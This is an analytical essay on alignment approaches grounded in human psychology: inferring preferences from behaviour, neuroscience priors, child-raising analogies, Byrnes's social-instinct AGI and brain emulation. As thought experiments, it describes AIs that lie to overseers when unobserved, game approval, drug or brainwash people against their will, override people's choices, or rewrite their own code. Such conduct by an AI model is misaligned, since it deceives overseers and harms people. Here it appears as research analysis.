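Here *d* is how much more the person values tea than coffee, and *b* is how reliably they follow that preference. When *b* is 0, each drink is equally likely to be chosen, and when *b* is very large, the person nearly always chooses the one they value more. Rawat and Rust derive a general form of the rule in which 1/*b* measures the influence of factors that the person knows about and the observer doesn't.

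Suppose someone chooses tea 88 per cent of the time.

| b | d | b × d | P | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | Mildly prefers tea and follows the preference reliably |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | Strongly prefers tea but follows the preference loosely |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 | Prefers coffee and tends to choose against the preference |

The choices reveal only the product of *b* and *d*. Watching the person make a more important choice wouldn't help separate the two, because if the higher stakes doubled *d* in every row, all three explanations would predict 0.98.

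For tea, it seems reasonable to assume that *b* is positive, which rules out the third explanation. The observer still doesn't know how strong the preference is. That doesn't matter when a machine serves one person, who gets tea either way, but it does when people have to share. Suppose Ann chooses tea 88 per cent of the time, Ben chooses coffee 88 per cent of the time, and there is only one pot. If Ann's preference has strength 1 and Ben's has strength 2, coffee is better for the two overall. If the strengths are reversed, tea is better. The observer can't tell these cases apart from Ann's and Ben's choices, which are the same in both.

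Even the assumption that *b* is positive isn't always safe. A smoker who wants to quit might still light a cigarette in 88 of 100 stressful moments. An algorithm that assumes a positive *b* will infer that he values smoking in those moments, and more data of the same kind will strengthen that inference. Researchers can build particular biases into the model, such as a tendency to overvalue the near future. But someone has to decide that a given pattern is a bias, because the smoker's behavior alone doesn't show whether it is one.

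Inferring the preferences of people who are still discovering what they like also depends on assumptions about them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best by treating the person's latest choice as the best one, but no method can guarantee that it will learn how much better that option is. If the observer assumes instead that the person follows the choice rule above with a known *b*, and that the person's own estimates converge on the truth, counting the choices also recovers the strengths of the preferences, once their total is fixed.

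A person's beliefs are also unknown. The gym member might think that paying the fee makes her fitter. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour leaves an agent's whole model of the world undetermined, including its rewards and how it thinks other things are related. Researchers can sometimes infer one unknown by assuming the others. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional tennis players want to win the game, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. Researchers can't assume the goal when it is what they want to find out.

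Some uses of the method don't require knowing the true reward. Rawat and Rust cite results showing that some predictions about how people would respond to a new policy are the same under every reward function that fits the data. This helps economists forecast the effect of a tax. It is less helpful for an AI that has to act on people's values in circumstances unlike any in the data, where the best action can differ greatly depending on which of those reward functions it uses.

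### Looking at the mechanism

These results all concern an observer who sees only behaviour. A complete science of human thought would also describe the mechanism behind it, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this can matter. In an appendix, they imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has inferred from his confidence that he will.

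Now suppose an observer can read Alice's program. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance is above one half, or it might estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is *below* one half. Both programs make the same move in this hand, but it seems obvious which one Alice would have if she wanted the money.

It seems obvious because the variables have descriptive names, such as one for the probability of winning, whereas neurons have no names. Armstrong develops this point in a later online post, *Learning human preferences*, which distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation. White-box knowledge also covers the algorithm that produces the behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels identifying which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences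 and which select actions.

Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for inferring an algorithm from behaviour, but not for labelling the algorithm's parts. Someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram. They could also apply the label "action selector" to almost the whole brain, so that the other two parts only pass signals along. This labelling is even simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't require specifying the boundaries between parts. It is nearly the same as the indifferent planner in the earlier paper.

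One commenter on the post objected that preferences might not be part of the algorithm, but only a way for onlookers to interpret it. Another thought Armstrong was underrating simplicity. When two hockey teams switch ends, it is much easier to describe what happens next if one has described each team's goal separately from its tactics, so a good short description of the players would probably contain something like their preferences. This is a point in favour of the mechanism, but it doesn't overturn the theorem, because the indifferent pair can contain the same short description, including the teams' goals, all labelled as planner. Still, once a scientist has found the part that changes when the teams switch ends, labelling it correctly may take only a modest further assumption. Someone, apparently Armstrong, replied that this division might come easily only to someone who already thinks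 about minds as people do, and that researchers should find out by experiment.

Neuroscience may also provide a candidate for the label. If Byrnes is right about the Steering Subsystem, builders could start with its innate drives. But these drives are not the same as values, since a smoker's brain may reward nicotine even though he wants to quit.

### A starting point in mammals

Sarma and Hay propose that neuroscience could provide the starting assumptions for inferring human values. They informally divide these values into three parts: mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. An AI would start with a rough model of the mammalian values and refine it by observing people. In one of their thought experiments, the AI studies all digitised literature and film, and its simple model gradually comes to reflect the more complicated values of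 human society.

*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) offers a more detailed version with three parts. The first covers the reward systems that all mammals share, which a standard classification lists as play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. The second covers human elaborations of these systems, such as group membership, storytelling and giving gifts. The third covers what people have added by thinking about their own values.

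The proposed benefit is faster learning. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but misses what it means to the family. A robot that knew nothing about attachment might need many examples to understand why people keep animals they don't eat, and it could do damage while it was learning. Expecting mammals to form attachments would reduce the number of examples it needed.

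This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Sarma and his co-authors don't claim to deduce values from behaviour. They take the missing assumptions from biology, so the quality of those assumptions depends on the biology. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) raises this concern and calls for a programme to replicate the key findings. It notes a dispute over whether emotions are largely innate, as the list of seven systems implies, or whether people mostly construct them through social inference. If people construct them, the list would be a poor starting point. Even a correct list would leave open whether each system reflects what people value. Rage is a mammalian reward system, but few people would want a machine to treat an outburst of rage as a guide to their values.

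### How people infer one another's values

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Most of the gym member's friends, for example, would say that she means to go and doesn't get round to it. Because the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this agreement must rest on shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone.

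If people have such assumptions, builders may be able to give them to a machine. In his post, Armstrong suggests some: preferences change more slowly than beliefs, a sudden change in preferences usually goes with a personal crisis, and a red face and shouting indicate anger. A few of these might be enough for an algorithm to plausibly separate a brain's beliefs, preferences and biases, or the three might be so entangled that even a great many examples wouldn't separate them. Armstrong doesn't know which is true.

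He has also sketched a fuller method. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people would build in the assumptions and definitions, and the AI would do most of the inferring. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* describes the method as starting from "partial preferences", simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to how the person was thinking about the choice at the time. The method puts preferences about preferences at higher levels than preferences about things, and combines them from the top down. The smoker's wish to be free of his craving could then count for more than the craving.

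These replies seem to me mostly right, and they support a modest version of the original idea. A better science of human thought would narrow down the possible accounts of what people value, and ordinary human judgement could narrow them further. Language models may already have learned many of the necessary assumptions from human writing. But observers who share these assumptions can all be wrong about someone, especially a person from another culture or with a condition they don't understand. A machine that relied on the same assumptions would make the same errors.

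### From what people value to what is good

Even if the builders overcome all these difficulties and learn exactly what people value, they still have to decide whether a machine should act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that nobody can conclude what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. They treat behaviour as the "is" and the person's reward function as the "ought". But what someone values is also a fact about that person. A machine might correctly infer that a man enjoys humiliating his colleagues, and an observer who studied the choices of slave owners could have inferred quite accurately that they valued owning slaves. It wouldn't follow from either inference that anyone should help them.

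This step is easy to miss because the word "value" has two meanings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral principle in discussions of alignment. The book also cites philosophers and other researchers who stress that people's preferences change over time and that a single number may not capture everything that matters to them. Even if AI builders measured preferences perfectly, they would still have to choose whether to serve a person's present preferences or the ones that person will have in ten years.

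Some conflicts between people are less deep than they look. Sarma and Hay distinguish values from positions with the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. One asks for Indian food because she likes spice, and the other asks for Italian because he likes noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits them both. A very capable AI might find many solutions like this, but it could not find one for a person whose underlying value is that someone else should lose.

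A machine could also do wrong by serving one person's values too efficiently. People who are not perfectly rational get less of what they want than they could, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine maximising such a person's reward function would gain by overriding the person's choices. They admit that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination. One could add a preference for making one's own decisions to the reward function, but someone would then have to decide how much weight to give it against health or money, and how to treat people who say they don't care about it.

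Some philosophers hold that what is good is what people would value if they were fully informed and had thought carefully. If they are right, a complete science of human thought could in principle predict what people would value under those conditions, and the gap between understanding how people think and knowing what is good would be much smaller. But the science couldn't establish that these philosophers are right, and it would need a definition of careful thought before it could make the prediction. If careful thought led two people to different conclusions, the AI's builders would have to choose between those conclusions.

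## Giving a machine human social drives

If developers can't write down good values or infer them from behaviour, they could try to copy whatever produces good values in people. Few parents can define kindness precisely, yet many of their children become kind. Under this proposal, researchers would study the innate drives behind human kindness as carefully as they study human intelligence, then build both into a machine.

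In the strongest version of the builders' argument, the machine also has human social drives. This version replaces B3, the premise that anything that thinks as people do wants what people want. The new premise is that anything that thinks as people do *and has their social drives and a suitable upbringing* will want roughly what people want. This is much more plausible, because thinking, drives and upbringing together cover most of what could explain a person's values. But it makes B1 and B2 harder to satisfy, since the builders must also understand and reproduce the drives.

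### Reasoning about a machine from human psychology

In a 2017 paper, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly argued that if an AGI imitates the essential computations of human cognition, reasoning from human behaviour is legitimate and crucial to making it safe. If a machine works as people do, what psychologists know about people is evidence about the machine. Writers on AI safety usually warn against anthropomorphism, or treating a machine as if it were a person, and Jilk and his co-authors think it would be a mistake for other kinds of AGI. *Bounded Alignment* also argues that expectations about AGI safety should draw much more on animals and humans, the only general intelligences that exist so far.

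The inference is sound only for the parts of human cognition that have been copied. Someone who reproduces human memory in a machine can expect it to forget things as people do, but can't expect it to be generous. So the argument Jilk and his co-authors make also requires the machine to have human drives, and they offer a reason why it might.

The paper suggests that basic drives that promote social interaction may be essential for developing cognitive abilities. These drives come before concepts and language, and they shape what a child learns. A child with no interest in other people would miss most of what they could teach it. If the same is true of a brain-like AGI, developers who left out the social drives would build a less intelligent machine, so they would have a commercial reason to include them. The paper also proposes rewards that fade as a drive is satisfied, as the appeal of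 food does during a meal, so that the machine doesn't pursue any one thing without limit.

Byrnes disagrees. In *Two subsystems*, he treats kindness to friends as optional for intelligence and only attention to people as possibly necessary. Someone can be interested in people without wishing them well, as a confidence trickster is. If learning requires only that interest, developers could include it and leave out sympathy without making the machine less capable. Jilk and his co-authors claim only that social drives *may* be essential, and even if they are right, it would still matter which drives are essential.

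### Goertzel's plan and Sotala's reply

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already proposed something similar in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written debate about AI risk with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. People at the Institute had argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Goertzel answered that nobody was planning to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI goals that look friendly and a roughly humanlike architecture, but make it more rational than people in choosing actions that serve its goals. Its makers would then raise it "in a caring way" and integrate it into society.

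Kaj Sotala, who was working for the Institute, agreed that Goertzel had a valid complaint and tried to answer the actual plan. His draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, has eight numbered premises, which run roughly as follows:

0. People will eventually lose control of the AGI's goals and behaviour.
1. It doesn't matter whether the AGI understands what they wanted unless that understanding guides its actions in the right way.
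2. To make the understanding guide its actions, the builders need some way of defining their intentions.
3. They also need to define the concepts that make up those intentions.
4. The AGI may exploit any difference between its concepts and theirs, and the results are likely to be catastrophic.
5. Common-sense concepts are complicated, and most have no fully satisfactory definition.
6. An AGI without human inductive biases, the built-in leanings that make people generalise from examples in similar ways, would most likely mislearn the concepts even if it seemed to have learned them.
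7. The AGI's concepts are likely to be hard to read, so nobody could properly check them.

Sotala concludes that even an AGI built and raised according to Goertzel's plan would have a very large chance of being unfriendly.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Sotala writes that an AGI whose concepts were mostly right but whose idea of "time" differed from ours might end up destroying humanity. This seems too strong as a general rule, since people's concepts also differ and they mostly get along. But people rarely pursue a concept literally and thoroughly, with great power. The rationality Goertzel wants to add would make his AGI more likely to do so, so in this respect his plan would be safer if the machine were more human.

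Premise 6 is weaker against Goertzel than against other designers, because he proposes a roughly human architecture that might supply some of the biases Sotala assumes are missing. Sotala would have to show that this architecture isn't similar enough to a human one. One reader of the draft pointed out that Google Maps picks the destination people have in mind without sharing their concepts. Another, with a background in theoretical computer science, complained that numbering the paragraphs made an informal argument look formal when it didn't even define an AGI. These are fair criticisms of a draft. Sotala still has a good reason to doubt that careful raising will be enough, but no reliable estimate of how often it would fail.

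Goertzel and Pitt (2012) write in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that guaranteeing friendliness seems unlikely to be possible. They look instead for ways to make a new AGI significantly more likely than not to be friendly.

### Why a loving family is not enough

Many people besides Goertzel favor raising an AI like a child. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, suggests that researchers who want a robot to share human goals should look at the parents, grandparents and preschool teachers who bring up human children. An online essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, proposes building an AGI that is brain-like throughout, not only in how it perceives, and raising it in a caring and supportive environment. The essay argues that no reward formula could capture human interests, so the AGI would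 have to learn them through its upbringing.

Yudkowsky objected to this idea in 2008. A child raised kindly tends to become kind because the child's brain already contains a response that turns kind treatment into kindness. An AI would need the same response, and someone would have to put it there. If its makers built an AI that only wanted to maximise the number of paperclips and then gave it loving parents, it would still only want to maximise paperclips. He added that it should be easier to program an AI to be nice unconditionally than to become nice if its parents are kind but strict. That comparison applies better to a machine whose makers write its responses line by line than to one that learns most of its behaviour. But a learning machine still needs something that makes kind treatment lead to kindness rather than, for example, better manipulation of its carers.

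Byrnes likewise thinks an AGI would need both appropriate innate social instincts and appropriate life experience to have prosocial goals. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in human families from birth, with affection and gentle but firm boundaries, and he notes that these stories often end with serious injuries. He agrees with Jilk and his co-authors, who wanted to reverse-engineer the social instincts and install them in their AGI before raising it in a loving family.

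In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander questions Yudkowsky about how much children and AIs really differ. Punishing a child for stealing cookies could teach the child that stealing is wrong, or only that getting caught is bad. Alexander asks why an AI wouldn't internalise ethical prohibitions when most children do, and whether researchers could find out which features of a mind lead it to internalise a rule. Yudkowsky replies that everything Alexander has named goes wrong at once, along with several other things. He doesn't think it would be enough for three of them to happen exactly as they do in a typical child. He accepts that a child might avoid a harmless red button for life because they never experimented enough to learn that it was safe. But he thinks people have innate machinery for stealing and getting caught in particular, so a child's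 honesty about cookies is poor evidence about how a mind without that machinery would behave.

Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show that Alexander's research question is bad. If scientists learned why children internalise some rules, AI builders might be able to reproduce the cause. This repeats the repaired argument, which depends on the innate machinery.

Upbringing still matters. Byrnes points out that people from very different cultures have systematically different ideas of a good life, and that severe neglect in childhood can do terrible damage. But a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release. Parents can shape how a child behaves at home, yet the child may grow up, move away and settle into habits they dislike. Byrnes therefore thinks builders should start by assuming that an AGI's long-term behaviour will depend on its innate drives and the real world, and only then allow for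 its childhood. That childhood could have lasting effects if, for example, the AGI rewrote its own code early on to preserve what it wanted at the time.

Raising an AGI with a human carer could also make training much slower. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AGI might run a thousand times as fast as a person and live through 20 years of experience in a week. If its training required 5,000 hours of live conversation with a carer, those hours alone would take about 30 weeks of nonstop talking. Teams that did without the carer would finish much sooner. To save time, several copies could talk to different people at once and combine what they learned, or the AGI could learn mostly from sped-up videos. Byrnes thinks people often overestimate how much children need direct teaching. One reader replied that babies learn much better from interacting with people than from watching them. If the same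 is true of machines, videos may not be enough.

A few engineers have begun working on robots that develop in stages. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* describes a design in which simpler social abilities support later ones. It reports simulations in which a simple agent transfers what it has learned from one prosocial behaviour to another, but these results are little evidence about whether a general intelligence would stay kind.

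### Controlled and social-instinct AGI

Goertzel's plan left vague which drives to install and how, and Byrnes has spent years on that question. In the series he revised in January 2026, he distinguishes two routes to a brain-like AGI with acceptable motives. In "controlled" AGI, the makers decide exactly what the machine should want, such as to design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and then try to make it want that. In "social-instinct" AGI, they reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human moral feelings, edit them and install them. They know the machine's goals in less detail, but trust it because they know where those goals came from.

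Builders could combine social instincts with control, for instance by adding social drives to a controlled AGI to protect against unexpected behaviour. Byrnes recommends research on both approaches. He is more hopeful about social instincts because people prove that minds with them can exist, whereas nature contains no example of a controlled AGI.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) starts from a scenario in which someone has discovered how the human cortex produces intelligence and used the discovery to build a powerful AGI. The AGI lies and cheats in pursuit of its reward and is indifferent to human welfare. The programmers know this and ask Byrnes what reward function they should write instead. Byrnes assumes this scenario rather than predicting it from data, but it shows where he thinks the difficulty lies, because the builders already understand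 how people think and their AGI is still dangerous.

Byrnes reasons that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently humanlike AGIs probably can too, and that if people can't, humanity is in trouble whatever it builds. This is a reasonable argument for investigating human drives, but it shows only that a humanlike AGI *could* do well, and people can also bring about a terrible future. Byrnes accepts this and notes that some people are helping with the problem while others are making it worse, so he wants a detailed theory of how genes and drives lead to such different adults.

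### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes proposes that four related drives explain much of human social life. They differ in whether a person regards someone else as a friend or an enemy, and in whether that other person is thinking about them.

| | Any feelings the other person has | The other person's feelings when thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | **Sympathy Reward:** their pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is unpleasant | **Approval Reward:** it is rewarding when they think well of me and unpleasant when they think badly of me |
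| Enemy | **Schadenfreude Reward:** their suffering is rewarding | **Provocation Reward:** it is rewarding to annoy them and pick fights |

Approval Reward comes from the same circuit as Sympathy Reward. The circuit produces it when a friend's pleasure is about oneself, as when the friend smiles at a present one gave them. Approval Reward makes people want others to like them, credit them for helping and not blame them for harm.

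Sympathy Reward alone would produce an AI that wanted people to feel as much pleasure and as little displeasure as possible. A powerful enough AI could do this by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. It might kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever material produces the most pleasure. Byrnes has imagined worse futures, but he wants people who like their ordinary lives to be able to go on living them.

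He thinks Approval Reward restrains this tendency in humans. People who want their friends' approval come to imagine that approval when nobody is watching, and eventually take pride in being honest or in respecting what others want. They may care how a cartoon character would judge them. They have nothing to gain from brainwashing the character, who doesn't exist, so they don't simply want a result in the world. This kind of pride seems to be part of the reason ordinary people don't force pleasure on others who have refused it.

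But an AI with only Approval Reward could also be dangerous. If it mainly wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into admiring it, and then alter their brains so they could admire it more. Byrnes finds the effects of this drive harder to predict than those of sympathy, and the effects of the two together harder still.

An AI's behavior depends heavily on what it learns to be proud of. Suppose its developers make it want the approval of Hugh, who values honesty. Hugh will approve when the AI is honest, but also when it only seems honest. Byrnes suspects the AI would more easily learn to be proud of seeming honest, because how it comes across predicts Hugh's immediate reaction. The AI could then lie to Hugh whenever it expected not to be caught.

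Byrnes prefers a less direct route. His example is Bob, who loves the taste of wine. Bob finds other wine enthusiasts exciting and comes to admire them, and since they would admire a connoisseur, he becomes proud of being one. Byrnes believes he acquired his own scrupulous honesty in a similar way, from an innate dislike of feeling confused. He would like to give an AGI the same dislike, hoping that it comes to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. Such an AGI would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it thought, even if they didn't want to hear it.

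This rests partly on one man's account of his own motives, and Byrnes is still unsure of the mechanism. He also wonders whether such a convoluted arrangement would survive new technology or the AI's changes to itself. He says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but calls it his favourite because the alternatives he can think of seem even worse.

### Which drives to leave out

Byrnes wants to copy only some human social instincts. He would leave out schadenfreude and the urge to provoke, and he sees no use for status-seeking, bloodlust or teenage angst. He doesn't think an AGI needs the human drives behind play, loneliness or lust either. People sometimes say an AGI must love humanity, but he expects whatever is useful in love to work on much the same principles as sympathy and approval.

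The simplest way to remove spite would be to make the AI treat everyone as a friend. In Byrnes's model, a setting in the brain marks each person as a friend or an enemy, and programmers could permanently set the AI's version to "friend". An AI without spite could still protect people from bullies, because it would sympathise with the victims and could work out that stopping the bully would help them.

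Byrnes isn't certain that removing spite would be harmless. In his account, people sympathise partly by briefly simulating what someone else feels, and a machine that lacks a major human emotion might be unable to simulate it. Builders might therefore have to keep spite at a very low level, or keep it only during training. One reader of the *Notes* suggested, with little evidence, that whatever produces friendship tends to produce enmity too, and that a more capable system would increasingly resist having only one of them. Byrnes thinks friendship and enmity have partly separate brain circuits, but he acknowledges that some other helpful and harmful instincts may be impossible to separate.

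### Attaching a drive to a learned concept

A reward function for sympathy has to respond when the AI thinks that someone is happy. But a memory learned from scratch has no labels. Byrnes describes it as vast numbers of entries along the lines of "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". There has to be a way to identify which pattern represents the thought that someone is happy before the reward function can respond to it.

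He divides the problem into three parts. The AI needs concepts of human emotions that something outside its learned model can detect. It has to use those concepts when it thinks about people. Those thoughts then have to trigger the rewards.

For the first part, builders could imitate the brain. The AI would have humanlike emotions and learn concepts for them, and a fixed circuit would identify those concepts by their connection to the AI's own feelings. Alternatively, the AI could watch people until it learned to predict their emotions, and programmers could then look inside it and label the concepts they found. Byrnes leans towards this second approach. Builders could also write the emotional concepts by hand, but he thinks that would fail because the hard part is connecting each emotion to all the sights, sounds and situations that go with it, which the AI has to learn anyway. All three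 approaches would benefit from a comprehensive model of human emotions, which nobody has.

Labelling creates another dilemma. Suppose programmers use a smile detector to label the AI's thoughts about happy people. If they keep updating the labels, the AI may eventually invent artificial faces that trigger the detector, and the updates will teach it to treat those faces as happy people. If they stop updating, the labels will stay attached to old concepts as the AI's understanding of the world changes, until they no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable. He tentatively prefers to keep updating, partly because human societies already live with that risk.

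He would follow the brain fairly closely to make the AI think about people and their feelings. The machine would find it rewarding to pay attention to people, and it would use face and speech detectors to detect when it was doing so. Videos could then provide experience for Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward would require talking to live people who could judge the AI, since nobody in a video is thinking about it. Its makers would have one advantage over human parents because they could choose whom it admired.

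### The wrong circle of concern

Even if the drives work, the AI may apply them to the wrong things. People seem to have innate detectors for other people, based on faces, voices, movement and touch. These detectors reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but they leave many cases open, such as flies, whose feelings some people care about and others don't.

An AI could care about too few things or too many. If its detectors missed people, it might treat human welfare as most people treat the welfare of bacteria. If they responded too widely, it might divert resources from people to the comfort of teddy bears. The reader who doubted that friendship could be separated from enmity also described an intermediate case, in which the AI cares about everyone but much less about those who are far away or politically different. Such an AI might pass every test involving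 its makers and still be ruthless towards foreigners.

Better detectors wouldn't completely solve the problem, because people also influence their own sympathies. The negative half of Sympathy Reward makes a stranger's suffering unpleasant to think about, which can lead someone to help, but they may also avoid the thought and stop caring. An AI with the same drive could learn the same habit. Byrnes is inclined to tune the AI to care specifically about people, and to rely on people's own wishes to protect animals. Animals' treatment would then depend on how much people cared about them, and many people would object to that choice.

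### When one motive crowds out another

Byrnes also worries that an AI's desire for good outcomes could eventually overwhelm its honesty and respect for norms. He debates this in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist imagines an AI that wants as much pleasure in the world as possible but also wants to follow society's norms. It might never break a norm, but it could gradually shift the norms, without consciously planning to, until they allowed what it wanted.

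The optimist answers that an AI with enough foresight would notice the gradual shift and, if it cared about being a good influence, object to it as it would to a sudden one. He adds that a very strong Sympathy Reward would override every other motive and a very weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should help without taking over. The pessimist grudgingly accepts this but says the argument isn't conclusive.

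A simple example shows why he is right. Suppose an AI cares for a woman who has refused a drug that would keep her in constant bliss. Its reward for each action is her pleasure multiplied by the strength of its sympathy, *s*, plus a number that covers everything else, including its effort and its shame at breaking a norm.

| Action | Her pleasure | Everything else | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
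| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help as she asks | 2 | −1 | 2*s* − 1 |
| Drug her against her will | 10 | −9 | 10*s* − 9 |

If *s* is below 0.5, the AI does nothing, and if *s* is above 1, it drugs her. Between 0.5 and 1 it helps as she asks, so a good range exists, as the optimist expects. But suppose the AI then invents a drug that gives her 34 units of pleasure instead of 10. The total for drugging her becomes 34*s* − 9, which is more than the total for helping whenever *s* is above 0.25. Helping is worth the effort only when *s* is above 0.5, where drugging her now has the higher total. The AI therefore no longer helps her as she asks at any strength of sympathy, even though nobody has changed its drives.

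The example assumes that a large enough benefit can always outweigh shame. An AI that ruled out some actions entirely would not drug the woman however good the drug was, and many people treat some norms that way. Builders would need to know how Approval Reward produces such norms in people and whether it would do the same in a machine. Byrnes now thinks the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but he regards it as a real way for the plan to fail and doesn't know what the right balance is.

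Competition could upset the balance too. Even if one company built a generous AGI, its rivals might gain an advantage by making theirs less generous.

### An easy safety argument and a hard one

Byrnes describes two ways to argue that an AGI with social instincts is safe. The easy argument is that the AGI falls within the human range in every respect, so whatever is true of people is true of it. Nobody would need to understand how drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings, because people have seen the results in each other for centuries.

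The hard argument applies to an AGI that falls outside the human range in some respects. Scientists would have to work out exactly how each aspect of innate drives and life experience shapes human moral intuitions, and how those effects would change in the new machine. Byrnes compares this knowledge to a textbook that nobody has written yet. He thinks builders will need the hard argument because an AGI will almost certainly be outside the human range. It is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and it could have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a human skull.

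Byrnes doesn't know how greater intelligence would affect the motives of a machine with human social drives. He sees no obvious correlation between intelligence and good aims among people. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and, by his account, a good person, but he plainly despises William Shockley, who was also brilliant and shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor. Even a clear pattern among humans might not hold far outside the human range of intelligence.

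The reverse engineering will probably also be incomplete. Byrnes suggests that we might realistically hope to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 per cent of human social intuitions and behaviour, though these figures are only illustrative. The missing part could be important. If it included whatever makes people stop when someone begs them to, the AGI might be pleasant in most situations but terrible in that one. Tests could reveal some of the gaps, but Byrnes doubts that testing the AGI in a closed environment and inspecting its internals would be enough.

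The improvements that Byrnes wants to make also mean that we can't simply rely on our centuries of experience with people, because none of it is with people who feel strong sympathy and no spite at all. Removing each harmful drive may make the AGI better, but it also makes human behaviour a less reliable guide to what the AGI will do. If the builders remove none, more of the evidence from human behaviour still applies, but much of it is evidence of human cruelty.

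Byrnes concludes that there are no easy guarantees about what social-instinct AGIs would be like. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* says "No one knows" how to make a brain-like AGI safe. The optimist in his dialogue claims only that the plan might work, which he considers progress over having no plan.

At least one author of the 2017 paper has also become less confident. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), Seth Herd, who spent about two decades in cognitive psychology and neuroscience before turning to alignment, still endorses much of the paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions". He says he only half accepted those conclusions at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors. He still finds comparisons with people useful, partly because people are also goal-directed, deceptive and sometimes very dangerous. But he no longer thinks the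 paper's framing is adequate for aligning an AGI, even a fairly humanlike one.

Herd thinks an AGI probably won't have human prosocial instincts because they are difficult to reverse-engineer, and he cites Byrnes's long and rather lonely attempt as evidence. He also argues that people are not well aligned outside their particular social setting, which an AGI would not share even if it had their instincts. Better neuroscience could eventually make it possible to copy the instincts, but it would not by itself give the AGI a human's place among neighbours and equals.

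## Full and partial copies of the human brain

Nobody yet knows how to reverse-engineer the drives behind human kindness, but AI developers could avoid the task by copying a whole brain. If they scanned a kind person's brain and ran an exact model of it on a computer, the model would have that person's drives and memories and the effects of their upbringing, including the parts scientists don't understand.

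### What a perfect copy carries over

Suppose technicians make an exact working copy of the brain of Maria, a nurse who is devoted to her patients. The copy would start out as devoted as she is, even if the technicians didn't know which circuits make her sympathetic. Another team could have a complete theory of Maria's mind and still use it to build something like Byrnes's bank-balance AI, which wouldn't care about the patients.

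B3, the premise that anything that thinks like people wants what people want, is therefore true of a perfect copy of Maria, but only because the technicians left nothing out, including her values. Understanding her helps preserve those values only if the technicians use that understanding to make the copy more accurate.

A faithful copy has to do more than behave like the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a *simulation* if it matches a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing the process that caused them. An *emulation* matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal process, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state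 of the writer's brain. If someone asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it had no such memory.

In practice, the technicians would also need some theory. Byrnes points out that even the fastest computer can't run *Pong*, a video game from 1972, in real time by simulating every transistor in the chip. He concludes that copying a brain without understanding it is impractical, so engineers will have to decide which details to leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues list many details whose importance is unknown, including hormones, direct electrical connections between neurons, and glial cells (brain cells other than neurons). A wrong choice could remove something that Maria's kindness depends on. But the technicians could get these choices right by studying how cells work, without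 any theory of what makes a person good.

### Whose brain to copy

A perfect copy leaves two premises to test: that what people want is good enough (B4), and that the AI stays good when it has more power, runs in many copies or lives in strange circumstances (B5). The first depends heavily on whom the builders copy, because the procedure would reproduce a tyrant as faithfully as a nurse. At a workshop summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Randal Koene, who founded an organisation that promotes emulation, raised the possibility that a single malicious person could upload themselves and dominate everyone else.

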